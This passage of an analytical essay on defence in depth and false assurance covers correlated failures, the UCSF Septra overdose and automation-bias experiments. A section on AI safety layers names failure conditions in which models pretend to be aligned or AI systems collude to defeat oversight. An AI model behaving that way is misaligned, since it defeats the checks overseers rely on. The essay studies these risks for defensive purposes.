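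Ron and colleagues also tested whether majority voting helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three with voting failed 131 times. They rightly treat this large improvement, a cut of two-thirds, as a reason to use the method. But if the programs had failed independently, as multiplying their failure rates assumes, a group of three would have averaged only about 0.3 failures, a cut of more than a thousandfold.

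### A reader who can see the machine's marks

Unlike these programs, a human reviewer can often see what another layer has decided. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) extends the difficulty model to this situation, using breast screening as its case. Software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a specialist, called the reader, decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The reader still examines every X-ray, so the reader can also miss a cancer that the software has marked.

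Their first model had the reader and the software searching separately, after which the reader judged everything that either had found. They were not satisfied with it. Nobody could be sure that readers worked in this order, or that they would judge a spot the same way whether they or the software had noticed it first. Their second model therefore gives the reader two miss rates:

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds) + P(reader misses | software fails) × P(software fails)

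They worked through an example with invented but realistic figures, counting only patients who have cancer.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the software has marked the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the software has missed it | 18% | 90% |

On these figures, the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers but 46% of those the software missed. Difficult cases make up only a tenth of all cancers but 39% of the software's misses.

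On these figures, better software may also help only a little. If engineers cut the software's miss rate by a factor of ten on the easy cases, which are far more common, the reader's overall miss rate falls only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Even perfect software would leave it at 16.6%, because the reader still misses some cancers that the software has marked. All this assumes that the reader's habits stay the same, and Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive if they notice the software improving.

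According to the paper, the jump between 40% and 90% may not mean that readers rely on the marks in difficult cases. The "difficult" class may be a mixture of cases that both reader and software usually get right and cases that both usually get wrong. The same jump would then appear even if the reader ignored the software.

However many cases it contains, a record of who missed what cannot show whether the machine and the reviewer missed the same cases because those cases were hard for both, or because the machine changed the reviewer's judgement. To tell these apart, researchers need to see how people judge the same cases with and without the machine. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study with this design, in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both ways.

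### How engineers allow for dependence

Safety engineers usually have no such experiment, so they have developed rules for cases where they know dependence exists but cannot measure it. For human error, the standard rules come from a 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst first estimates N, the probability that the second person fails when working alone, then chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second person fails given that the first has failed. The table applies the formulas to a reviewer with a miss rate of 20% who works behind a check that misses 10%.

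| Level of dependence | Formula | Conditional miss rate if N is 20% | Share of errors that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 2% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 24% | 2.4% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 31.4% | 3.1% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 60% | 6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

When the pharmacist works as usual, her conditional miss rate is 32.8%, close to the rate for moderate dependence. If she relaxes after a pass, her rate is a little below that for high dependence.

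The formulas change the estimates most for very reliable people. Someone who misses one error in a thousand when working alone has an estimated conditional miss rate of about 5% at low dependence and 14% at moderate dependence. Training that person to be even more careful would hardly change the estimate, while moving from moderate to low dependence would cut it by almost two-thirds.

The method's weakness is that analysts choose the level by judgement, based on factors such as how close together the two tasks are in time and place and how similar the people are. The constants in the formulas also come from expert judgement rather than a fit to data. In the table, an analyst who chooses "low" instead of "high" reduces the estimated risk from 6% to 2.4% without changing anything in the workplace.

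Oil, gas and chemical companies often use a different approach, which is to refuse credit to a layer until it meets certain conditions. McLeod (2016), in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies*, sets out the conditions in IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in process plants. A protection layer must reduce the risk at least a hundredfold and be available at least 90% of the time. It must also have four characteristics:

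- Specificity: it guards against a single hazardous event.
- Independence: it does not depend on the other protection layers.
- Dependability: the company can count on it to do what its designers intended.
- Auditability: somebody can inspect it to confirm that it works.

A hundredfold reduction in errors means a miss rate of no more than 1%. The pharmacist on her own reduces errors fivefold. Behind the software she reduces them about threefold, and less than twofold if she relaxes. She would not meet a hundredfold standard in any of these cases, though she may be well worth employing.

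McLeod, a human factors specialist, argues that layers made of people are especially hard to keep independent. Several controls often depend on the same person or team, so a single cause such as fatigue, distraction or poor training can defeat them all. Giving the controls to different people helps less than one might expect, because they still work for the same managers, and a bonus scheme that rewards speed would encourage all of them to cut corners. He adds that cross-checks by colleagues may be less effective than companies assume, and that Swain and Guttmann recognised this in 1983. Some companies do not count any control that depends on human performance as an independent layer.

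One of his accident cases shows how two human defences can fail to be independent. A crew was preparing to send an inspection device through a pipeline from a chamber called a launcher. The valve between the launcher and the pipeline was closed, but the crew believed it was open and began pumping in nitrogen from a truck. The launcher could safely hold 350 pounds per square inch, and the truck could supply far more. Almost at once, the needle on the launcher's gauge, which only went up to 100, swung to zero. The crew took this to mean no gas was flowing and asked for more pressure. The launcher gave way within two minutes.

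The company had relied on a safety review before the job and on workers stopping if they were in doubt. The review took place but did not deal with the danger of overpressure. The crew had no doubts, so they did not stop. McLeod uses the case to argue that companies should spell out what they expect of people. It is also a good example of dependence, because both defences needed somebody on the job to realise that pressure could build up in the launcher, and nobody did.

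Engineers can also search for such connections directly. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, describes how assessors look for components, services or operating conditions through which the failure of one protection could impair another. It adds that using two different technologies is not enough unless engineers show that the difference helps against the relevant failures.

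In the prescription example, this kind of search would turn up the patient's record. If the record gives the wrong weight, the software and the pharmacist will both calculate the wrong dose. This is a common-cause failure rather than shared difficulty, because the error may be very easy to spot for anyone who knows the correct weight. Weighing the patient again would therefore help in a way that better training for the pharmacist wouldn't.

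Keeping layers independent can also remove a safeguard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used differently written programs in its A320 family of aircraft, while Boeing decided against this for the 777. Boeing's reason was that the method would have restricted communication between its software and system engineers, which was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, a hospital pharmacist who never speaks to the doctors won't absorb their assumptions, but she also won't hear from them that a patient's kidneys are failing.

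### Layers of AI safety

AI developers have adopted the idea of defence in depth and the arithmetic that goes with it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much protection is provided by a stack of alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as people intend. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together in one case in 10 billion. If they always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail together in one case in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

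The combined failure rate could be close to the worst case even if the techniques seem different. Suppose that 1% of cases defeat all ten techniques, and that the techniques fail independently in the rest. Each technique could still fail 10% of the time on average, so testing it alone would show the same failure rate as before. But the chance that all ten fail would be at least 1%, and adding more techniques with the same weakness would never bring it below that.

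Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A second technique replaces the human ratings with ratings from an AI system that follows written principles. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

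- The capabilities of AI systems become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training when they meet new situations.

The two techniques other than human feedback are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems, so a company that used all three would have much less protection than one would expect from the number. Dung and Mai recommend giving priority to techniques that fail in different conditions, even over techniques that fail less often. For the same reason, the pharmacist was better off with the worse but different software. Dung and Mai are hopeful, for example, about combining debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, with representation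 engineering, which changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. They judge that each is strong in most of the places where the other is weak.

The analysis, which its authors call exploratory, is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. It records whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition, but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail, and the covariance depends on both. Some of the entries are also doubtful. The summary table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

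Dung and Mai left monitoring and human review out of their comparison, but the fourth condition also applies to a final reviewer. If people cannot tell good answers from bad ones, their ratings will reward some bad answers during training, and a reviewer checking the trained model's answers will have the same difficulty. The final review will therefore be weakest on the errors that human feedback failed to remove.

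Shared evidence can have a similar effect on groups of AI systems. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that AI agents that jointly authorise actions can fail together if they all read the same faulty information, even when they use different models. A person who approves the action based on that information is exposed to the same failure.

Some proposals for human review still multiply miss rates. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to a study that called AI models unsafe for laboratory work because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that the right question is how much safer a person becomes with the model's help. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, Radpour calculates that together they miss 20% × 30% = 6%. For a tired researcher who misses half of all hazards, the same calculation gives 15%.

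The general point is sound, since even a mediocre check can help somebody who makes mistakes. Radpour is also right that AI systems do not get tired, which removes one cause of error that two human checkers would share. But some hazards are hard for both people and machines to recognise, perhaps because the description of the experiment leaves something out, and multiplying the miss rates does not account for this shared difficulty.

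In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) shows how much the assumption of independence matters by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence would predict. A ratio of 1 means that the layers fail independently, and a higher ratio means that their failures tend to occur together. In the prescription example, the ratio is 1.64 with shared difficulty alone and 2.74 if the reviewer also relaxes. Applying these ratios to Radpour's 6% gives the following results.

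| Assumption | Ratio | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 6% |
| Shared difficulty | 1.64 | 9.8% |
| Shared difficulty, and the person relaxes after a pass | 2.74 | 16.4% |
| Break-even with the person alone | 3.33 | 20% |

With shared difficulty alone, the AI still halves the number of hazards the researcher misses, so Radpour's case for using it still holds, although the 6% figure is wrong. If the researcher also relaxes, most of the benefit disappears. If the researcher comes to miss more than two-thirds of the hazards the AI missed, the pair does worse than the researcher would alone. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the researcher acts on every correct warning.

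Radpour calls correlated errors, such as a person uncritically accepting a wrong AI output, the most dangerous situation. He expects errors to stay largely uncorrelated as long as the AI only advises or audits, but he also describes people under pressure as coming to rely on the AI, which gives reason to doubt this. Errors are therefore least likely to be independent when the researcher is tired, which is also when multiplying the miss rates gives the largest predicted gain.

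The order of work also affects whether the errors stay uncorrelated. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, whatever their training or employer. An AI that only advises can therefore raise the ratio if its verdict appears on the screen before the researcher has looked for hazards.

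## How a passed check gives false assurance

A reviewer can reasonably worry less about an item that has passed an earlier check, because the check has removed some of the errors. *False assurance* is any confidence beyond what the check justifies. Separating it from justified confidence requires working out how many errors are left.

### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose 50 of 1,000 prescriptions contain an error, and software catches 90% of the errors without ever flagging a correct prescription. It stops 45 errors, which leaves 5 among the 955 prescriptions that pass. The chance that a given prescription is wrong was 5% before the check and is about 0.5% after a pass. In general, if a share p of the items contains errors and the check misses a share m of those errors,

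P(error | passed) = p × m / (1 − p + p × m)

A passed prescription has a 0.5% chance of error, so a pharmacist can reasonably relax somewhat, but she has false assurance if she treats it as certainly correct. A pass is weaker evidence that a prescription is correct where errors are more common. By the formula, if half of all prescriptions were wrong, 9% of those that passed would still be wrong.

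Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how much time AI saves, gives a formula for how long a sensible reviewer should spend on each item. It treats checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of turning up an error that is there and has not yet come to light. The best checking time is

κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

Here q is the chance that the item contains an error, κ is the average time it takes to find one, R is the time it takes to fix it, and c is the loss from missing it, also in minutes. If q is below the threshold q₀, checking takes more time than it saves.

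Suppose an error in a prescription takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to fix, and a missed error leads to 100 hours of work. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above about 0.08%.

| | Chance of error the pharmacist assumes | Best checking time on that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier check | 5% | 20 minutes |
| After a pass | 0.52% | 9 minutes |
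| After a pass, if she thinks the risk is ten times lower than it is | 0.05% | None |

Cutting the check from 20 minutes to 9 is sensible. Eliminating it saves another 9 minutes per prescription but adds about 26 minutes of expected loss from missed errors. Under the formula, too much trust leads to greater losses than too little. When the true risk is well above the threshold, a reviewer who underestimates the risk tenfold loses nearly five times as much as one who overestimates it tenfold.

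Lijo also concludes from this model that a reviewer with accurate beliefs stops checking once the remaining risk is too low to justify another minute, and that this threshold is the same whatever the earlier check has done. In the example, about 0.8 errors per 1,000 prescriptions get past the pharmacist with or without the software. The software saves the hospital 11 minutes of her time per prescription but adds almost no safety. The number of escaped errors starts to drop only when an earlier check is so good that the risk after a pass is already below the threshold.

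Lijo found that this result no longer holds exactly if the chance of finding an error changes as the search goes on. The model also assumes that the reviewer gives full weight to the harm from a missed error, although in a hospital the patient bears most of it. And the errors that survive a check are usually harder to find than the rest. If they took 10 minutes to find instead of 5, the pharmacist should spend about 11 minutes on a passed prescription, not 9. But the model shows that even a perfectly rational reviewer can respond to a safety measure by spending less time checking, so a hospital that wants fewer errors has to decide what the reviewer should do with the time saved.

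### When adding a check does harm

With too much relaxation, the check and the reviewer together can miss more errors than the reviewer would miss alone. This happens when

check's miss rate × reviewer's conditional miss rate > reviewer's unaided miss rate

Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20% of errors. The organisation adds an earlier check that misses half of them, and the reviewer, trusting it, now misses 60% of the errors that reach her. Together, the check and the reviewer miss 50% × 60% = 30% of errors, more than the reviewer missed alone.

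| Out of 1,000 errors | Reviewer alone | Reviewer behind the check |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the check | – | 500 |
| Stopped by the reviewer | 800 | 200 |
| Escaped | 200 | 300 |

The organisation may not notice, because its records show the 500 errors that the new check stopped but not the errors that the reviewer would have caught in the past.

This result cannot arise only because the check and the reviewer tend to miss the same errors. If the reviewer worked exactly as before, every error that escaped both would be one she would have missed anyway, so at most 200 could escape. Since 300 escaped, she would have caught at least 100 of them without the check. A check that only catches errors can therefore do harm only by changing how people work.

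The condition also shows that weak checks are riskier, because a much smaller drop in the reviewer's attention is enough for them to do harm. The check and the reviewer together can never miss more errors than the check alone. A check that misses 10% of errors therefore cannot make things worse for a reviewer who misses 20% on her own, even if she stops reading altogether. If the check misses half of all errors, the pair does worse than she would alone once she misses more than 40% of the errors that reach her. If it misses 80%, that threshold falls to 25%.

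A low average miss rate can hide a type of error that the check always misses. Software that misses only 10% of all wrong doses may miss every dose that is wrong because the patient's record has the wrong weight. For these errors, the check does harm if a pass makes the reviewer any less careful. Whether a pass should reassure the reviewer depends on which errors the check can detect.

### Where the excess confidence comes from

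Often the check tests something narrower than people assume. Most people know that a spelling checker will pass "fifty milligrams" when the author meant fifteen, but the limits of other checks are easier to forget. In 2011 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) announced a new pharmacy in which robots picked and packaged medicines for its hospitals, and reported no errors in the first 350,000 doses (UCSF, 2011). If an error means that a package differs from the order, then by a standard statistical rule this is good evidence that the robots made fewer than one error in about 100,000 doses, but it is no evidence that the orders were right.

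The same announcement described a future step in which nurses would scan a bar code at the bedside, "verifying it is the correct dosage for the patient". Such a scan compares the package with the order in the computer. If the doctor ordered the wrong dose and the robot packed it as ordered, the two will match.

Layered defences also give false assurance by hiding one another's failures. When one defence fails and the next stops the error, nothing visible happens, so nobody has a reason to repair the first. Reason wrote in 1990 that elaborate defences in depth make a system opaque to the people who control it. Cheap computing had moved operators further from the process, and they spent much of their time only checking that it stayed within limits. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called the resulting overconfidence the "fallacy of defence in depth".

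An earlier layer can make it hard to notice that a later one has failed. Suppose a clinic produces 50 wrong prescriptions a year, software stops 45, and 5 reach a pharmacist. If she misses 20% of them, one wrong prescription a year reaches a patient. If she stops reading and signs everything, all five do. Even then, assuming that errors arrive at random, a month in which no wrong prescription reaches a patient is still quite likely.

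| Pharmacist | Software | Chance of a month with no wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | Working | 92% |
| Signs without reading | Working | 66% |
| Signs without reading | None | Under 2% |

Without the software, the clinic would probably discover within weeks that its pharmacist had stopped reading. But the software would make two months out of three look perfect, and a manager could easily take those months as proof that the last layer works.

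Reason thought that most organisations learned about their safety mainly from reports of accidents and injuries. Layers of defence make such reports rarer. He also noticed that managers faced with a bad safety record often blame careless operators and point to the safety devices they have installed, but a list of devices doesn't show that they still work. Reason also expected that fewer hidden weaknesses would be enough to cause an accident in simpler systems, because those systems have fewer defences. His argument supports inspecting the layers regularly, but gives no reason to remove them.

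People upstream may also take less care because they know that a check follows, so more errors may enter the system. The condition for harm is based on a fixed number of errors and leaves this out. With the check that misses half of all errors, a reviewer who relaxes slightly and misses 35% of what reaches her lets 175 of 1,000 errors escape, fewer than the 200 she would miss without the check. If doctors also make 20% more errors because they rely on the check, 210 escape. Either change alone would have kept the total below 200.

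The evidence that people behave like this is thin. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), written by a surgeon under a pen name, cites Matthew Crawford's argument that drivers slow down on roads that look dangerous, and that some roads with "less safe" features have fewer crashes. The comparison is loose, because drivers protect themselves by slowing down, while a doctor who prescribes carelessly endangers someone else. Organisations, however, do sometimes cut one check because they trust another, as UCSF did.

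### The overdose at UCSF

On 26 July 2013, Pablo Garcia, aged 16, entered UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, and one of his regular medicines was the antibiotic Septra. He should have taken one tablet that evening, but a nurse gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and made the case the core of his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

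Jenny Lucca, a doctor training in paediatrics, had already ordered the drug. Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains that a pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. Lucca typed 160, but the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software multiplied her figure by the boy's weight, 38½ kilograms, and arrived at 6,160 milligrams, or 38½ tablets.

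Lucca therefore made the mistake while responding to a check. The screen accepted her entry, and she believed she had ordered a single tablet. The mistake would have been much harder to make on paper. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's point that a handwritten order would simply have named the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them. Lucca would have had to write "38½ tablets" herself.

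The software warned Lucca that the dose was too high. She overrode the warning, probably because most of the alerts she had seen were unnecessary, according to a summary of the book on ALiEM, a medical education site. O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, an extract from the book, mentions that even ordering Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child set off an alert. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) reports that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts".

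This was the only automated check in the sequence that compared the dose with what a patient could safely take, and it worked. But once Lucca had overridden it, the order carried a doctor's signature, so people who handled the order later could reasonably assume that a doctor had considered the dose and found it acceptable.

UCSF did not allow an order to go straight from a doctor to a nurse. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, another extract, describes how the pharmacist Benjamin Chan had to approve every medication order for the children's wards. He worked in a small satellite pharmacy that the hospital's investigation later found too busy and too open to distractions, as Skeptical Scalpel reports. Chan expected an order for 160, and the order contained that number. Seegert reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw what they expected, so they noticed that the numbers were right but missed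 the wrong unit.

Chan's approval made it look as though two professionals had independently agreed on the dose. But both had accepted the same number without noticing its unit, and the pharmacy itself had requested the 160.

The order then went to the pharmacy robot, a $7 million machine that sealed the tablets in bar-coded packets and put them on half a dozen plastic rings. Technicians sorted the rings by location and sent them to the ward. A pharmacist used to check the robot's work. On his blog Rough Type, Nicholas Carr quotes Chan's explanation that the hospital dropped this step because it had paid so much for the robot's accuracy.

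The robot packed exactly what the order specified. But counting tablets by hand had also served as a check, although nobody had designed it as one. A person who has to count out 38½ tablets for one dose has time to wonder why. Skeptical Scalpel thinks that a pharmacist 20 years earlier would probably have questioned the order, and Carr is almost certain of it. UCSF lost this check when it gave the counting to a machine, and it did not record the loss. The nurse received sealed, labelled packets that looked like the product of a careful process.

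The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had doubts about the number of tablets. She scanned the bar code on the first packet, and the computer confirmed that the full number was the intended dose. This meant only that the number matched the order, but to Levitt it seemed to mean that the dose was safe for the boy.

Levitt, a nurse, had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a shift on a ward she did not know. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and decided against it. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so neither of them objected. Levitt unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all.

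Staff discovered the error only after the patient complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling, and said he felt "numb all over" (*Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare*, The Hospitalist, 2016). He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

### What the scan could have told the nurse

Two of the six layers the order passed, the robot and the scan, could not catch a wrong order because they checked against the order itself. Their miss rate for this kind of error was 100%, so including them when multiplying the layers' miss rates did not lower the overall chance of a miss. After Lucca signed the order, only Chan and Levitt were in a position to judge whether the dose made sense.

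The scan should not have reassured Levitt about the order. If, before scanning, she had thought it equally likely that the package held the wrong number of tablets, that the order was wrong, or that the boy really needed 38½, a matching scan would have ruled out the first explanation. The chance that the order was wrong would then have risen from one-third to one-half. The real rise would have been much smaller, because the robot hardly ever made mistakes. But a successful scan could never have made a wrong order less likely, and if it made nurses even slightly less willing to stop a wrong order, it did harm in those cases.

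Still, Levitt's reaction is easy to understand. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are". On most days the scan and the dose would both have been correct, so the scan would have seemed a good way to judge the dose. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Levitt's social position also mattered. She was a visitor on the ward, and to stop the dose she would have had to contradict a doctor, a pharmacist and the software. According to Skeptical Scalpel, the investigation found that the culture may have discouraged staff from questioning either authority or the computer.

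The risk was also known in advance. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013), a teaching case on weight-based dosing errors in children, warned that order-entry software could make staff complacent. A US government patient-safety site published it four months before the overdose.

A single disaster cannot show whether the layers did more harm than good overall, because the times when a scan stops a nurse from giving a tablet to the wrong child get little attention. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter says that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and recalls illegible prescriptions and charts that only one person could read at a time. The case supports a narrower conclusion, that a hospital should know which errors each layer can detect and make sure that the staff who rely on a pass know this too.

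### Experiments with AI reviewers

Two experiments from 2026 tested false assurance by using AI models as reviewers. Researchers can give a model the same item repeatedly and change only the assurance that comes with it, so they can measure the effect of that assurance more cleanly than in a hospital. The results do not show how a nurse or a pharmacist would behave.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied models that look for security flaws in computer code. Programmers often give such models the output of a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao used pairs of real functions (short pieces of a program), each consisting of a flawed version and a programmer's repaired version. A typical flaw is a missing safeguard, such as a check that text will fit into the space reserved for it.

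The models received each function with different notes from the analyser. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances, which described a safeguard that the flawed function lacked, or false alarms, which were claims that the repaired function still lacked the safeguard the programmer had added. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model set-ups from four companies and 16,572 reviews.

True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which could have been chance. One model detected 11 points fewer of the real flaws with false assurances than with true notes about the same operations. In a second round, four of seven new models lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly and often raised it, because a model told that a safeguard was missing looked for it and found it. The models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

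The difference between the two kinds of false note is the most useful result for understanding false assurance. An alarm gives the reviewer something to check, and checking tends to reveal when the alarm is false, whereas an assurance removes the reason to check. The models could have checked either kind of note against the code. UCSF's staff could also have checked the dose at any point, but after the override, each passed check gave them less reason to do so.

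The effect in ordinary use would be smaller than 19 points, because the researchers invented the false assurances and real analysers presumably produce them less often. If 5% of a tool's assurances about flawed code were false, a loss of 19 points on those cases would lower overall detection by about one point. The experiment also used only isolated functions in two related programming languages. It shows that the models gave false assurances too much weight, but not how much damage this does in practice.

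An earlier pilot by Liu and Gao suggests that even true information can reassure too much. One model judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with the analyser's facts. When the researchers presented the same facts as a checklist of points to settle, the score fell to 5 or 6, because the model called more functions safe after working through it. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the result fits the UCSF case, where completing the required steps may have felt like confirming that the dose was right.

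Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions but failed on new ones. The researchers got better results by having the model compare each note with the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had turned out to be false before it gave its verdict. When the assurances were false, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

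Lijo's experiment concerned a reviewer's belief about how often errors occur. One AI model drafted short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Another model reviewed the briefs and could look up each figure in the filings. The filings were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not remember the answers. The reviewer's instructions stated the cost of checking, the cost of a missed error, and the drafter's error rate.

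When Lijo gave the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, although it tended to check either everything or nothing. It switched from nothing to everything near the rate at which the stated costs made checking worthwhile. Lijo then told it that the drafter erred 3% of the time when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when it was given the true rate. On average it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none.

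All of the harm came from reduced effort. The reviewer was as able to find errors as before, but given what it believed, skipping the checks was close to the sensible choice. In Liu and Gao's study, by contrast, the models accepted specific claims that they could have tested. Lijo's reviewer needed an accurate error rate, and advice to be more careful would have been a poor substitute. The experiment used one reviewing model with explicit costs, and Lijo says that it is not direct evidence about people, who are rarely given explicit costs and error rates.

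People more often form such beliefs from experience, which can mislead them when errors are rare. In the example at the start of this section, 5 of the 955 passed prescriptions were wrong. A pharmacist who checked 100 of them perfectly would probably find no errors. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, 100 clean results justify believing that fewer than about 3% of passed prescriptions are wrong, a limit nearly six times the true rate. She could reasonably stop checking if the rate were below 0.08%, but to show that with the same confidence she would need about 3,600 clean results in a row, counting only prescriptions she had checked carefully and not those she had merely signed.

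## How a machine's advice changes the reviewer's judgement

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to *omission errors*, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and *commission errors*, in which the reviewer follows the machine's wrong advice. A pharmacist makes an omission error if she approves a tenfold overdose because the software gave no warning, and a commission error if she accepts an overdose that the software proposed.

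Neither error proves that the person was biased. Anyone who relies on a good but imperfect machine will sometimes make mistakes as a result, even if relying on it is the best policy. To show bias, researchers have to rule out other explanations.

### Four explanations for one wrong approval

Suppose software recommends 400 milligrams of a drug for a patient who should get 200 because his kidneys are failing. The kidney test is on another screen. The pharmacist approves the 400, for one of these reasons:

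- Complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The software has been right for months, so she never opens the kidney test. She could be just as complacent on a day when the software makes no mistakes.
- Automation bias in weighing evidence. She opens the test, sees the result, and decides that the software must have allowed for it.
- Anchoring, the pull that any number exerts on a later estimate. She works out a dose herself, but she starts from 400 and does not move far enough away from it.
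- Reasonable deference. Suppose the software is right in 94% of such cases and she is right in 80%, their mistakes are unrelated, and only two doses are possible. When they disagree, the software is right about four times in five, so she should follow it. This patient happens to be the fifth case.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, because a person who stops looking once the machine has given its output shows both. But the four explanations predict different results if the hospital changes one thing at a time.

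| Explanation | Kidney test appears beside the recommendation | The 400 comes from a student, not the software | She learns that the software is right only half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | She catches the error | She checks, and catches it | She checks more |
| Bias in weighing | She may still approve | She rejects the dose | She still trusts the software too much |
| Anchoring | The 400 still pulls her estimate | The pull remains | The pull remains |
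| Reasonable deference | She weighs the test against the software's record | She relies on her own judgement | She relies on her own judgement |

### Students at a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises its results. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

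Eighty students each completed eight runs on a simple flight simulator, each lasting a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button for each of 100 events, when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

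| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid caught 97% of the six unannounced events, so how hard the events were to notice cannot explain why the aided students missed so many.

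Reasonable deference explains more, since the aided students did better overall. If every event counts equally and the students had relied on the aid just as much, it would have stopped helping only when it was wrong about 20% of the time, rather than the actual 12%. A student might sensibly leave the gauges to the aid to concentrate on the main task, tracking a target with a joystick, but the aided students tracked it no better and found the work just as difficult. And when the aid told them to press a button, they could have checked by looking at a gauge that they knew to be accurate.

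Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain the errors well either. The students guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so on average they underrated it but still followed it. This is a good reason to define overreliance by what people do, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends, and to measure trust separately. Beliefs still mattered somewhat. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more.

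### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

A student who followed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked but believed the aid instead. Skitka tested these possibilities with written scenarios that, in effect, put the kidney test next to the recommendation.

Seventy students imagined flying a plane with two engines when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed the first engine was normal and the second was failing. The students decided 18 times which engine to shut down, each time with different information about the risk and the reliability of the computer and gauges. For example, the computer might be right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

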